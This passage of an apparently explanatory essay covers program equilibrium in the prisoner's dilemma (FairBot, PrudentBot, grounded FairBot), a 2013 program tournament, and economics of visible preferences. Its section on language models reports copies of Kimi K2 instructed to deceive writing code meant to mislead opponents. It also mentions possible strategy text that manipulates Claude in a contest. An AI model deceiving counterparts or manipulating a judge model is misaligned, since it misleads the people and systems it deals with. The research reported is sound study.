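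A degree-16 bound is enough because the proofs to be verified are short compared with k, but it may be far from practical. The sixteenth power of the number of binary digits in k exceeds k until k passes 10³². The true threshold could be much lower, but nobody has computed it, and Levine lists finding an explicit threshold as an open problem.

Finding the proof could also take far too long. Critch and colleagues describe a search through all possible texts in alphabetical order. With 100 printable characters, there are 10¹⁰⁰ texts of just fifty characters. They point out that the theorem doesn't depend on the search order, so designers could have both programs try the right proof first and finish in a fraction of a second. The designers would need to know roughly what kind of opponent to expect, but they wouldn't have to agree on a program text, as users of the matching program do. Critch's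 most general result covers programs with different code and different limits on proof length. Each program must cooperate if it finds a proof that the other will, and its limit must be higher for opponents with longer code.

PrudentBot is harder to adapt to limited proof searches. Barasz and colleagues expected all their results to carry over "with the right parameters", but Critch and colleagues listed the existence of a limited PrudentBot as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues have now built one that uses the same limit k for both of its tests. It defects against CooperateBot and DefectBot, as intended. Whether it cooperates with FairBot or with itself depends on an unsolved problem in logic.

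The difficulty comes from the DefectBot test. Before cooperating with FairBot, PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot's search for a proof that DefectBot cooperates will fail. Proving that no proof of up to k characters exists may take more than k characters. The unlimited PrudentBot got around this by using a stronger proof system, but that doesn't help here. If the proofs are too long, PrudentBot and FairBot will defect against each other, and so will two PrudentBots. Giving the DefectBot test a much larger limit might help, since a proof that the search fails always exists, however long.

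### Well-meaning programs that defect

FairBot defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Critch and colleagues compared it with a program they call CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two CUPODs defect against each other if the limit on their proof search is large enough. This is surprising because CUPOD seems nicer than FairBot, and if its proof system is sound, it never defects against a program that cooperates with it.

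The proof is the same as for two FairBots, with the moves swapped. If there is a short enough proof that both CUPODs will defect, both will find it and defect. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, it follows that such a proof exists. Each program defects because it has correctly proved that the other will, and both get 1. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and staff the corresponding question about FairBot, around 95 percent got it wrong, even after five minutes of discussion.

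More reasoning makes the CUPODs worse off. If each can search only proofs of up to ten characters, neither finds a proof, so both cooperate and get 3 each. With a limit far above the threshold, they get 1 each. The reverse is true of FairBots, which get 1 each with a tiny limit and 3 each with a large one. Better reasoning can therefore make an agent with the same goal more or less competent, depending on how it uses what it proves.

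Critch and colleagues conjectured that when FairBot meets CUPOD, FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved this for their formal system, for any limit on proof length. They designed the system so that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof always gives another proof of the same length. CUPOD is FairBot with those words swapped, so the two must make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect while CUPOD cooperates, which gives FairBot 5 and CUPOD 0.

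Duclaux and colleagues also corrected Critch and colleagues' claim that a program called DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. DIMCID is meant to protect itself against exploitation by defecting if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect". But in logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, so a proof that DIMCID won't cooperate also proves its condition for defecting. Its defection is therefore self-fulfilling, and with a large enough limit it defects against everyone, just as DefectBot does.

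These results don't require the programs to be certain about each other. In another of Critch and colleagues' examples, a program cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with probability at least q. If q is 0.95, two such programs both cooperate at least 90 percent of the time.

Critch and colleagues suggest that companies and other institutions could use the same idea. Suppose two institutions each have a policy of cooperating if they can tell that the other will. They inspect each other's rules, culture and staff, then sign a statement that both will cooperate, with the inspection records attached. Each can tell from the document that the other will cooperate, so both do, which makes the statement true. The document isn't a contract and includes no penalties. If an institution works like CUPOD, cooperating only because it doesn't understand its partner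 well enough to predict defection, cooperation might break down once each can inspect the other. Critch and colleagues advise such institutions to change their policies before becoming more transparent.

The theorem gives this suggestion only limited support. FairBots cooperate because a proof exists and they are sure to find it. An institution's staff must instead decide whether to believe a document, and they may reasonably suspect that the other side will ignore it. Critch and colleagues also only conjecture that a formal proof can have the document's simple circular structure. Barasz and colleagues thought that applying their own results to governments and companies would not be straightforward.

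### Proofs about conduct and proofs about goals

FairBot and PrudentBot don't refer to anyone's goals. They don't refer to payoffs either, which Duclaux and colleagues also note about their own programs. Barasz and colleagues proved that a modal agent treats two opponents alike if Peano Arithmetic proves that they make the same move against every program. A paperclip maximiser, a philanthropist and a hireling could each submit PrudentBot in a different programming language and get the same treatment from any modal agent, so the paperclip maximiser passes the payment test again.

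PrudentBot also works better than the matching program when machines submit their complete code, because a line that names a different goal matters only if it changes what the opponent does or how hard that is to prove. If a machine chooses its move by working out which one leads to the most paperclips, a proof that it will cooperate has to follow all that planning, and a limited search might not find such a proof. But a hireling that did the same planning for a wage would have the same problem, and either machine could avoid it by submitting PrudentBot.

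The unlimited PrudentBot responds to its opponent's policy, including what the opponent would do in a hypothetical match against DefectBot. The limited version also responds to the opponent's code, since it may defect against a cooperative program whose code is too tangled to analyse. Critch and colleagues count this as an advantage of limited FairBots because it rewards programs for being easy to understand.

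An agent's goal can still give it a reason not to submit PrudentBot, for example if the agent values never cooperating as an end in itself. With most goals, though, an agent that submits PrudentBot gives up only the chance to exploit a more trusting program.

Now suppose Cinque writes a program, GoalBot, that cooperates only if it proves both that its opponent will cooperate and that its opponent's utility function is human welfare. He has to turn the condition about utility into a precise statement about code. If he only requires the code to contain a line naming human welfare, a paperclip maximiser can add the line and never use it. If he requires a proof that the opponent always makes the best move for human welfare, he is testing conduct again, and a paperclip maximiser could submit a program that behaves that way. To test the goal itself, he needs a condition on how the program decides,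 such as that it estimates each move's effect on human welfare and picks the move with the highest estimate. Levine treats how to define an agent's goals, and how far anyone can recover them from its behaviour, as questions for further mathematics.

Löb's theorem doesn't help prove such a condition. It works for FairBot because a proof of cooperation leads to cooperation. A proof that a machine has human welfare as its goal doesn't give the machine that goal, so GoalBot has to prove the goal directly from the code. Two GoalBots that openly choose their moves for the sake of human welfare could each prove the other's goal this way, then use Löb's theorem to cooperate as two FairBots do.

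A paperclip maximiser that has to submit its own complete code can't get GoalBot to cooperate. A sound proof system can't prove the false claim that the maximiser wants human welfare, so GoalBot defects and the maximiser gets at most 1, whatever it does. A philanthropist under contract to spend its winnings on wire could pass GoalBot's test and get 3. The maximiser therefore fails the payment test against GoalBot, as it did against the predictor who read goals. If the rules allow it to submit another program instead, it can build a philanthropist and submit that.

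The outcome also depends on what a program does when it can't find a proof. A program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent has a bad goal will cooperate with a paperclip maximiser whose code is too tangled to analyse. GoalBot will defect against a philanthropist with equally tangled code, even if the philanthropist would certainly have cooperated.

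## Cooperation by running the other program, and contests between real programs

Proving what Cinque's program will do can be hard, and Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be impossible if his program is a large neural network. Tanya's program could run his program instead. The simplest design runs the opponent's program with Tanya's source code as input and copies its move. This design cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot.

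If both players submit this program, Tanya's copy runs Cinque's, which runs Tanya's, and so on. Each copy has to wait for the next one's output, so none ever finishes and neither player makes a move.

### A small chance of cooperating outright

Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) solves this with a program Oesterheld calls the ε-grounded FairBot. With some small probability ε, it cooperates. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program against its own and copies the opponent's move. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* shows that the program fits in a few lines of Python.

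Suppose both players submit this program with ε set to 0.1. Each copy draws a random number between 0 and 1, and cooperates outright if the number is below 0.1. One run might go like this:

1. Tanya's program draws 0.62, so it runs Cinque's program.
2. This copy of Cinque's program draws 0.35, so it runs Tanya's program.
3. This copy of Tanya's program draws 0.04, so it cooperates.
4. The copy of Cinque's program sees this and cooperates, and then so does Tanya's real program.

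Cinque's real program runs its own chain of simulations, with its own random numbers. A chain ends only when a copy cooperates outright, so both programs always cooperate. The probability that a chain contains exactly n simulations is (1 − ε)ⁿε, and the average number is (1 − ε)/ε, which is 9 if ε is 0.1 and 99 if ε is 0.01.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then repeats the opponent's previous move. The innermost copy corresponds to the first round, and each copy outside it to the next round. Other strategies for repeated two-player games can be turned into programs in the same way.

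### How small the chance must be

A smaller ε means longer runs, but a large ε makes defection tempting. Suppose Cinque submits a grounded FairBot and Tanya submits a program that always defects. She gets 5 when his program cooperates outright and 1 when it doesn't, so she averages

5ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε.

This is no better than the 3 she would get by cooperating as long as ε is at most one half.

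However, Tanya can find a better way to cheat. Suppose her program defects with a small probability d. His program nearly always cooperates, so each defection gets her 5 instead of 3, and she gains about 2d on average. But his program usually bases its move on a separate run of hers. With probability (1 − ε)d it sees a defection in that run and defects too, which usually leaves her with 0 instead of 3. Her average loss is about 3(1 − ε)d. Cheating occasionally doesn't pay if

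2 ≤ 3(1 − ε), or ε ≤ 1/3.

Below this limit, defecting at any higher rate doesn't increase a program's payoff either. The limit is easy to meet, because a chain averages only two simulations when ε is one third. In a later note, Oesterheld gives a limit of two thirds, but for a version of the game in which a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5.

The grounded FairBot can be exploited slightly. With ε at 0.1, it cooperates with DefectBot a tenth of the time, so it averages 0.9 in that match and DefectBot averages 1.4. PrudentBot also does not cooperate with it, because PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and no such proof exists for a program that sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld therefore relaxed PrudentBot's test to require only a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with, for example, 90 percent probability. With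 that change, the two programs cooperate. The grounded FairBot cooperates with the original, proof-searching FairBot without any such change.

### Three or more players

In a three-player game, each program would have to run two others. If ε is 0.1, each simulation starts 1.8 new ones on average, so the simulations can multiply without end.

Cooper and colleagues avoid this by fixing the simulation depth at the start. Their program reads a list of random numbers until it reaches one below ε, and counts the numbers before it. If the count is zero, the program makes an opening move. Otherwise, it runs all the programs, including itself, on shortened copies of the list. These simulations act as earlier rounds of an imaginary repeated game, and the program responds to the whole history of that game. No chain of simulations can be longer than the original count. Many simulations are duplicates,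 and a program that didn't store their results would always finish but have an infinite average running time.

Cooper and colleagues prove that if all the programs read the same list, the programs can sustain any payoffs the players could reach with a shared coin, as long as every player gets more than their minimax value. With separate lists, the programs can sustain fewer payoffs. In their example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and the others get nothing. But if two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9.

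Suppose one pirate's program defects three quarters of the time, using random numbers so far down its list that its choice stays the same throughout any one partner's simulations. Each partner then catches it with probability 3/4. One lawyer alone can't stop a defector, and because the partners have separate lists, they both catch it only 9/16 of the time. The cheating pirate averages 10.75 pieces, or about 10.66 if the partners retaliate by defecting instead, so it profits from cheating either way. If the partners shared a list, they would either both catch it or both miss it.

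Tennenholtz's matching programs could keep all three pirates honest without shared randomness, since any change to the text would reveal a cheat. Cooper and colleagues prove that no design based purely on simulation can achieve every outcome that comparing texts can in this setting. They also show that simulation can achieve the full range, except for payoffs exactly at the minimax value, in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's move.

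### When running the other program costs something

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), study games in which one player can pay to simulate the other before choosing a move. One example is a trust game that Cooper and colleagues use for another purpose. Tanya has $3, which she can keep or send to Cinque. If she sends it, it doubles to $6, and Cinque's program either returns $4 and keeps $2, or returns $2 and keeps $4. If Tanya can't see his program, he will submit the greedy one, so she keeps her $3 and he gets nothing.

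Now suppose Tanya can pay 10 cents to run Cinque's program. In one equilibrium, Cinque submits the greedy program 10 percent of the time, while Tanya runs his program half the time and otherwise sends the money without checking. She averages $3.80 and he averages $2, so both are better off. Some cheating remains because if Cinque's program were certain to be generous, Tanya would have no reason to pay for a check, and he could then gain by submitting the greedy one. If a check costs more than 50 cents, this equilibrium no longer exists and Tanya does better to keep her money.

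Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, when simulating the other player reduces the simulator's payoff by a given amount, it is computationally hard in general to decide whether simulation allows an equilibrium that both players prefer to every equilibrium without it.

Simulation can also hurt the agent being simulated. In an earlier example, a factory made a million paperclips if a paperclip maximiser and an anti-agent chose the same side, and the maximiser averaged half a million by choosing at random. If the anti-agent could run the maximiser with little computation and see its actual choice, it would always pick the other side, and the factory would make nothing.

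### Simulation and goals

A grounded FairBot responds only to how its opponent plays against it. It treats a paperclip maximiser and a hireling the same if they make the same moves, so the maximiser passes the payment test. Simulation also suits machines that have to submit their complete code, because the other side can run the code without understanding all the planning in it.

A goal can still matter in one case, when a machine works out its move while it is running. Suppose Tanya submits such a machine and Cinque submits a grounded FairBot. Her machine can't tell whether it is the real one or a copy simulated inside Cinque's program. If it is the real one, defecting gains at most 2. If it is the copy, cooperating makes Cinque's real program cooperate, which gains at least 3. When the two possibilities are about equally likely, even a causal agent should cooperate, provided it cares about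 what happens in the real game. A paperclip maximiser does, because it wants real paperclips. But a hireling that wanted only wages paid to that particular copy would have no reason to cooperate inside a simulation, where nobody would pay it, so the paperclip maximiser might do better.

### The 2013 tournament

In 2013 Alex Mennen ran a prisoner's dilemma tournament between programs on the forum LessWrong. Entrants wrote their programs in Scheme, a dialect of the programming language Lisp. Each program received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to return C (cooperate) or D (defect). It played every other program once, but never a copy of itself. If a program crashed or ran out of time, it was scored as if it had cooperated, and its opponent was scored as if the program had defected. The entrant with the highest total score won half a bitcoin.

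There were 21 entries. According to *Prisoner’s dilemma tournament results*, the top three all ignored the opponent's code and chose at random. A reader then ran the tournament another 100 times to average out the luck, which changed the order:

| Entry | What it did | Original score | Average over 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy | Chose at random, usually defecting | 39 | 34.95 |
| rpglover64 | Chose at random, with even odds | 38 | 32.03 |
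| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Chose at random, with even odds | 36 | 32.48 |
| selbram | Copied its opponent if the opponent passed a check; in practice, always defected | 34 | 36.15 |
| Quinn | Defected against everything except three CooperateBots | 33 | 37.08 |
| Three CooperateBots | Always cooperated | 24, 26 and 28 | About 26.1 each |

The three CooperateBots behaved identically but finished up to four points apart in the original tournament, so the random programs' narrow win is weak evidence that they were better. The reruns are more reliable, and programs that nearly always defected did better in them.

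The random programs had one advantage. Several entries simulated their opponents, but a simulation of a random program is only a sample, so the simulated copy might cooperate just before the real one defects. With the payoffs used here, this wouldn't have helped against a grounded FairBot. If the FairBot's ε were 0.1, a program that cooperated a fifth of the time would average about 1.86 against it, compared with 3 for cooperating every time. But there were few partners for mutual cooperation. Selbram's author had expected many more programs that copied their opponents, and designed the check to make selbram defect against programs that didn't simulate it in any meaningful way.

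Other entries failed. One crashed whenever it simulated a program that ran other programs. Another had such serious compatibility bugs that its author removed most of its features before the deadline. One entrant noticed before the contest that their simple program cooperated with DefectBot and defected against itself, but didn't bother to change it.

Quinn's entry also waited nine seconds before defecting, so that any program that ran it twice would run out of time. The delay gained Quinn no points but could leave an opponent with one point fewer. That makes sense only for someone who wants to finish ahead of the others, and one commenter complained that a prize for first place had made it a different game.

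Filan's podcast episode *49* (2026), an interview with Oesterheld, describes a similar problem in a later contest on the prediction market site Manifold. Entrants could submit up to three short JavaScript programs and also bet on which program would win. Filan, who took part, realised afterwards that the best plan was to submit two programs that cooperated only with a third, and then bet on the third. The first two would serve their author's goal very well despite scoring terribly. Many entrants submitted programs that cooperated if the opponent's code contained a string that seemed to promise cooperation. Filan doubted that this quite made sense, but thought it was better than nothing for programs that had little time to analyse each other.

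### Language models as authors and readers

Language models can write such programs much faster than hobbyists can, and they can also read them. Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner tested both abilities in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*.

For the reading test, the researchers used 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They gave a model each program's code and asked it to predict whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 87.6 percent correct. It still got 84.2 percent when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it wasn't just recognising famous strategies by their names. Reasoning step by step helped a great deal, raising the score of Mistral Small, a weaker model, from 40.2 to 79.7 percent. Programs that made random choices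 were harder to predict, as they had been for the simulators in 2013.

These scores are for models available in 2025. The task was also fairly easy, because predicting how a program treats an unconditional cooperator is much simpler than predicting how it treats a program that reads it in turn.

For the writing test, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had copies of one model, Kimi K2, play each other. Each pair met ten times. Before each meeting, both copies saw the code their opponent had used last time and wrote a new program, which could read the opponent's new program while running. The programs then played ten rounds of either the prisoner's dilemma or the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. Players gain a point for taking a coin of their own colour and lose two points when the opponent takes a coin of that colour.

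Some copies were instructed only to maximise their score, others to maximise it without deceiving or exploiting their opponent, and the rest to use deception where it would help.

All three types generally did best when paired with the cooperative type. The other two exploited it only moderately, and the deceptive type did not do much better than its opponents. A second model, GPT-4o, classified the tactics in each program. By its classification, the cooperative type mostly defended itself against its opponent's tactics and rarely tried to exploit anyone. The deceptive type tried to exploit opponents most often and was the only one that regularly wrote code meant to mislead.

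The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first meeting and much less afterwards. By then the model had a record of its opponent's play and could adapt when it wrote the next program. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler and ended up close to tit for tat. In these repeated games, access to source code seems to have mattered mainly at the start, when there was no record of play.

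Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average scores to calculate how a mixed population of agents that can read each other's code would change if the more successful types spread. In the Coin Game, the pure score-maximisers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, the population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type, depending on its starting mix.

### Holding skill fixed while the goal changes

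The tournaments don't test whether competence is independent of goals, because such a test would have to vary the agents' goals while keeping their skill the same. Entrants differed in programming ability, time spent and aims. In 2013, for example, some people submitted CooperateBot to provide a baseline, or because they didn't know Scheme well enough to write anything better.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner come closer, because the same model wrote every program. But all three types had the same basic goal of getting a high score, and their instructions differed in the methods the model should use to get it. Opponents saw the code but not the instructions, so they could respond to a type only through its programs.

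*The Open Strategy Dictator Game*, a contest announced in November 2025, has a design that could show more. Entrants describe a strategy in a few paragraphs of ordinary English, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays every strategy. In each match, one strategy reads another's description and then divides a sum of money between the two of them. A strategy's payoff is the logarithm of its share, so a very small share sharply lowers the payoff. A strategy that always splits evenly with its own kind averages −0.69 in those matches, while one that always takes 99 percent from its own kind averages −2.31.

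Since one model does all the playing, skill is roughly constant, and a description can state a strategy's goal as well as its behaviour. But entrants write their own descriptions, so the description of a strategy with an unusual goal may also be better or worse written. One commenter expected text that manipulates the model to do well in the contest. The organisers review entries by hand and reject clear attempts at manipulation, but subtler ones could get through.

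A cleaner experiment would use descriptions that differed only in the final goal, for example paperclips in one and staples in another. Half the opponents would see the goal and half would see only the rest of the description. If the paperclip strategies did worse only when opponents could see the goal, their response to it would be the likely cause. Adding a strategy that made paperclips for a wage would also test the effect of payment.

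## When it pays to have preferences that others can see

Economists have studied games in which the players see each other's preferences instead of their code. In these models, a player's preferences determine which move the player chooses, while a material payoff, such as money or the number of surviving offspring, measures how well the player does. When others can see a player's preferences, a player who cares only about the material payoff often doesn't end up with the most of it. Such a player would get the most when acting alone, since players with other preferences are partly aiming at something different.

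### Preferences as commitments

Suppose a thief is thinking of stealing Tanya's bicycle, which is worth $200. She could track the thief down afterwards, but this would cost her $300 in lost wages and wouldn't get the bicycle back. If she cares only about money, she won't pursue the thief, and a thief who knows this will steal the bicycle. A thief who knows she is vengeful won't steal it. Being vengeful saves her $200, and she never has to give up the $300 in wages. Like the traveller in Parfit's desert who would pay, she does better because someone else can foresee what she would do later.

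In *What to maximize if you must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) trace this idea to Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1960 about the value of being committed to a decision rule. They also credit Robert Frank, who argued in the 1980s that emotions can serve as commitments. For example, a conscience can make people keep promises they would gain from breaking, which makes them attractive partners if others can tell they have one.

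In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari turned the idea into a method that economists now call the indirect evolutionary approach. In ordinary evolutionary game theory, each individual follows a fixed strategy, and strategies that earn more become more common. In Güth and Yaari's approach, individuals have preferences and choose the moves that best satisfy them. The preferences then spread or die out according to the material payoffs of the people who have them, because successful people have more children or others imitate them. *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (Alger and Weibull, 2018) recounts that the players in Güth and Yaari's original example knew each other's preferences, and that a preference for reciprocity was stable. *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives* (Güth, 1995) applied the method to people like vengeful Tanya,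 who answer harm with harm even when it is too late to prevent the damage, and found that newcomers with this preference had more reproductive success.

### Two firms and a taste for output

Visible preferences can also pay in business. Suppose Tanya and Cinque own rival springs and sell bottled water. If they produce q₁ and q₂ units, every unit sells for 12 − q₁ − q₂ dollars. Production costs nothing, so Tanya's profit is

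(12 − q₁ − q₂) × q₁.

For any given q₂, her profit is zero when q₁ is 0 or 12 − q₂, and it peaks halfway between them. Her best output is therefore (12 − q₂)/2, and Cinque's is (12 − q₁)/2. Each output is the best reply to the other only when both produce 4 units. The price is then $4, and each earns $16.

Now suppose Tanya enjoys running a big business and values each unit she sells at an extra $3. She maximises (15 − q₁ − q₂) × q₁, so her best output rises to (15 − q₂)/2. If Cinque can see this, he expects her to produce more and cuts back his own production. She produces 6 units and he produces 3, which makes the price $3. She earns $18 and he earns $9, not counting the pleasure she takes in her sales. Tanya makes more profit than she did when she cared only about profit.

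If Cinque couldn't see her taste, he would keep producing 4 units. She would produce 5.5, and her profit would fall to $13.75. She gains from her taste only because of how he responds to it.

| Preferences | Outputs (Tanya, Cinque) | Price | Tanya's profit | Cinque's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both want only profit | 4, 4 | $4.00 | $16.00 | $16.00 |
| Tanya visibly values each unit at an extra $3 | 6, 3 | $3.00 | $18.00 | $9.00 |
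| Tanya has the same taste, but Cinque can't see it | 5.5, 4 | $2.50 | $13.75 | $10.00 |
| Tanya visibly values each unit at an extra $2.40 | 5.6, 3.2 | $3.20 | $17.92 | $10.24 |
| Both visibly value each unit at an extra $2.40 | 4.8, 4.8 | $2.40 | $11.52 | $11.52 |

Against a rival who wants only profit, Tanya does best with a taste worth an extra $3 per unit. At $6, her profit would fall back to $16, the same as with no taste, and above $6 it would be even lower.

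Cinque can play the same game. If Tanya values each unit at an extra t₁ and Cinque at an extra t₂, and both tastes are visible, her profit is

(12 + 2t₁ − t₂) × (12 − t₁ − t₂) / 9.

For a given t₂, this profit is highest when t₁ = 3 − t₂/4. If both could choose their tastes to maximise profit, each would pick $2.40, since 3 − 2.4/4 = 2.4. Each would earn only $11.52, but one that gave up the taste while the other kept it would earn even less, $10.24. The choice between having this taste and having none is a prisoner's dilemma for them, although their customers benefit from the lower price.

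Although most people can't choose their tastes, the owner of a firm can choose how to pay a manager. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, showed that when firms compete by choosing quantities, owners who want only profit will reward their managers for producing more than the profit-maximising amount. In one version, which Alger and Weibull work through, a manager's bonus depends on both profit and sales revenue. Suppose each unit costs $2 to produce and sells for 14 − q₁ − q₂ dollars, which leaves the same margin as before. In equilibrium, each owner offers a bonus proportional to 1.2 times the firm's revenue minus 0.2 times its profit. At a given level of revenue, managers lose money for each dollar of profit they make, even though the owners chose this scheme for the sake of profit. Each manager produces 4.8 units, the same as if they had the taste worth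 $2.40.

Economists call this strategic delegation, and it works only if the rival can see the contract. It can also make managers less aggressive. Fershtman and Judd found that when firms sell different products and compete on price, owners pay managers less than the full profit from an extra sale, so the managers have less reason to undercut the other firm.

In the duopoly, competition can favour firms whose managers are trying to do something other than maximise profit. Alger and Weibull use this result to question Milton Friedman's 1953 claim that businesses are unlikely to survive for long unless they behave roughly as if they were maximising profit.

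### Why a little distortion nearly always helps

The duopoly is not a special case. Heifetz and colleagues studied players who maximise

U = π + B(own action, rival's action, t),

where π is the material payoff and B is a distortion. The number t is the strength of the distortion and can be positive, negative or zero. When t is zero, B is zero too, and the player cares only about the material payoff. For Tanya's taste, B is t × q₁. For altruism, B is t times the rival's payoff, and a negative t makes the player spiteful.

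They proved that in almost every game, and for almost every family of distortions, some nonzero value of t gives a player a higher material payoff. The theorem assumes that the rival has no distortion and that both players see each other's preferences.

The proof considers what happens when t moves slightly away from zero. The player's material payoff in equilibrium changes at a rate equal to

(effect of own action on π) × (change in own action) + (effect of rival's action on π) × (change in rival's action).

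A player with no distortion has already chosen the action at the peak of the payoff curve, where the curve is flat. A tiny change in the player's own action therefore barely changes the payoff, and the first product is zero. The second product is zero only by coincidence. When it isn't zero, a small t of the same sign helps the player.

In the duopoly, if Tanya has a taste worth t per unit, her profit is 16 − t²/4 when Cinque can't see it and 16 + 4t/3 − 2t²/9 when he can. A taste worth ten cents per unit therefore lowers her profit by a quarter of a cent when it is hidden and raises it by about 13 cents when it is visible.

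Heifetz and colleagues also proved that if preferences that earn more keep spreading, the population can't converge to one in which everyone cares only about the material payoff. But not every distortion does well. In a situation where a little altruism helps, a little spite usually hurts, and vice versa.

Whether it helps to be visibly altruistic or visibly spiteful depends on the game. Alger and Weibull report that visible altruism is favoured when more effort from one player makes effort more worthwhile for the other, and visible spite when it makes effort less worthwhile. They speculate that hunting big game, which takes teamwork, could sustain more altruism than gathering roots and berries. In the duopoly, higher output from Tanya makes output less worthwhile for Cinque, so she would gain from a reputation for enjoying his losses.

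The same mathematics applies to mistakes. A firm that overestimates what customers will pay by $3 per unit behaves exactly like a firm that values each unit at an extra $3. A companion paper, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel's *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (2007), uses this interpretation in a family of games much like the duopoly. The population converges to a particular degree of overconfidence, and the players who forecast accurately die out. Here a flaw in reasoning skill makes an agent more successful because other agents can see it. Bostrom's footnote on the value of information allows for such cases.

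Besides observability, the theorem requires that players can change their actions by tiny amounts, that payoffs vary smoothly, and that the equilibrium isn't at the edge of the range of possible actions or arbitrarily close to other equilibria. It doesn't apply to the prisoner's dilemma, because a player can only cooperate or defect. If Tanya cares about Cinque's payoff less than a quarter as much as she cares about her own, defecting is still better for her whatever he does. Altruism that small doesn't change either player's move, so it neither helps nor hurts her.

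"Almost every game" is also a mathematical expression, so we can infer little from it about how often people meet the exceptions. A wheat farmer in a world market is too small to affect what any other farmer grows, so the farmer would gain nothing from loving wheat, even if others could see it. Alger and Weibull note that pure self-interest can't be beaten when a person's payoff depends only on their own choices, which may be nearly true in much of ordinary life.

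### Games with only a few moves

The economists Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya proved in 2007 that, in games with a finite number of moves, only efficient behaviour can be stable when players can see each other's preferences. Behaviour is efficient here if no other shared strategy would make both players better off.

Suppose the members of a large population meet in random pairs to play the prisoner's dilemma. At first, everyone cares only about their own payoff, so everyone defects and gets 1. Then a few conditional cooperators appear. They value mutual cooperation at 6, which is 3 more than its payoff, so they prefer it to the 5 they would get by defecting against a cooperator. They still prefer to defect against a defector. Because they can see whom they are facing, they can cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else. If they make up one percent of the population,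 their average payoff is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 3 = 1.02, while the selfish majority averages 1. Conditional cooperators therefore become more common.

The same trick works against any inefficient population. The newcomers lose nothing against existing members, because they copy them, and do better when they meet each other. If everyone already behaves efficiently, newcomers can't gain this way. Efficiency alone doesn't guarantee stability, but Alger and Weibull explain that efficient behaviour is certain to be stable if it is also the only best reply to itself in material terms.

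Two conditional cooperators might also both defect, because each prefers to defect if the other does. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya count a population as unstable if newcomers would do better in even one equilibrium, so their result doesn't show that newcomers will reach that equilibrium. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) gives some further reason for optimism. In its model of two-player, two-move games, where preferences are again visible, evolution produces some personalities that reward altruists and punish the selfish.

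Bullies can also invade a population of selfish players. In the hawk-dove game, two players compete for a prize, and each can fight (hawk) or give way (dove). Two hawks get −1 each, two doves get 2 each, and a hawk gets 4 against a dove, who gets nothing. When two selfish players meet, each plays hawk two thirds of the time and gets an average payoff of 2/3. A bully, who visibly loves fighting and always plays hawk, gets 4 against a selfish player, because the selfish player's best reply is to give way.

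Abhijit Banerjee and Jörgen Weibull studied a population with only three possible types: selfish players, those who always play hawk, and those who always play dove. With these payoffs, a mix of ten hawks to every three selfish players is stable. Both types average about 0.15, much less than the selfish players got before the hawks arrived. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's theorem implies that other preferences could invade this population if they were possible, since two doves get 2 each. How well everyone does when preferences are visible therefore depends on which preferences can arise.

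### The payment test in the duopoly

Suppose Tanya wants only profit and runs the firm herself, and Cinque can see what she wants. She makes $16. An equally skilled manager whose pay includes the right reward for output makes $18 in the same market, so Tanya fails the payment test.

She fails because she pursues her goal single-mindedly in full view of a rival, which is a disadvantage for almost any goal. Cinque, unlike the inspector who melted the enthusiast's paperclips, doesn't object to her love of profit. The theorem's payoffs needn't be money. If two machines competed for wire and counted their success in paperclips, a machine that visibly wanted only paperclips would usually make fewer of them than one that wanted something slightly different.

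Whether the owner gains depends on the terms of the manager's contract. A manager who received a fixed share of the profit would want the same outputs as Tanya and would also make $16. The owner does better only if the contract pays the manager for something other than the profit the owner wants.

The result also depends on how the players make decisions. Economists usually assume that each player treats the other's output as given and chooses the best reply to it, as a causal decision theorist would. Cinque cares about Tanya's taste only because he can use it to predict her output. If she wanted nothing but profit and he could see that she was certain to produce 6 units, he would still produce 3, and she would still earn $18. A follower of functional decision theory might produce 6 units and earn the same profit without any taste for output. If Cinque simply predicts her output and replies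 to it, her profit from producing q₁ units is q₁(12 − q₁)/2, which is highest at 6 units.

The duopoly is therefore a fair problem by Yudkowsky and Soares's standard. Tanya's trouble comes from combining her goal with a particular way of making decisions. But a better decision rule might not help both rivals at once. If both reasoned like this and produced 6 units, the price would fall to zero and neither would earn anything.

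Tanya also has the easier option of hiring the manager while still wanting only profit herself. Her goal puts her at a disadvantage only if she has to compete in person.

The economics therefore refutes the idea that competition must favour agents who want exactly what competition rewards. It also refutes Arbital's strong form for agents who have to act for themselves, show their preferences and choose best replies in the usual way. It doesn't refute the existence claim, because Tanya can want only profit and still plan flawlessly, working out her best reply as accurately as the manager does. In this duopoly, wanting only profit costs her $2 of a possible $18, much less than the paperclip enthusiast lost.

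### Choosing whom to deal with

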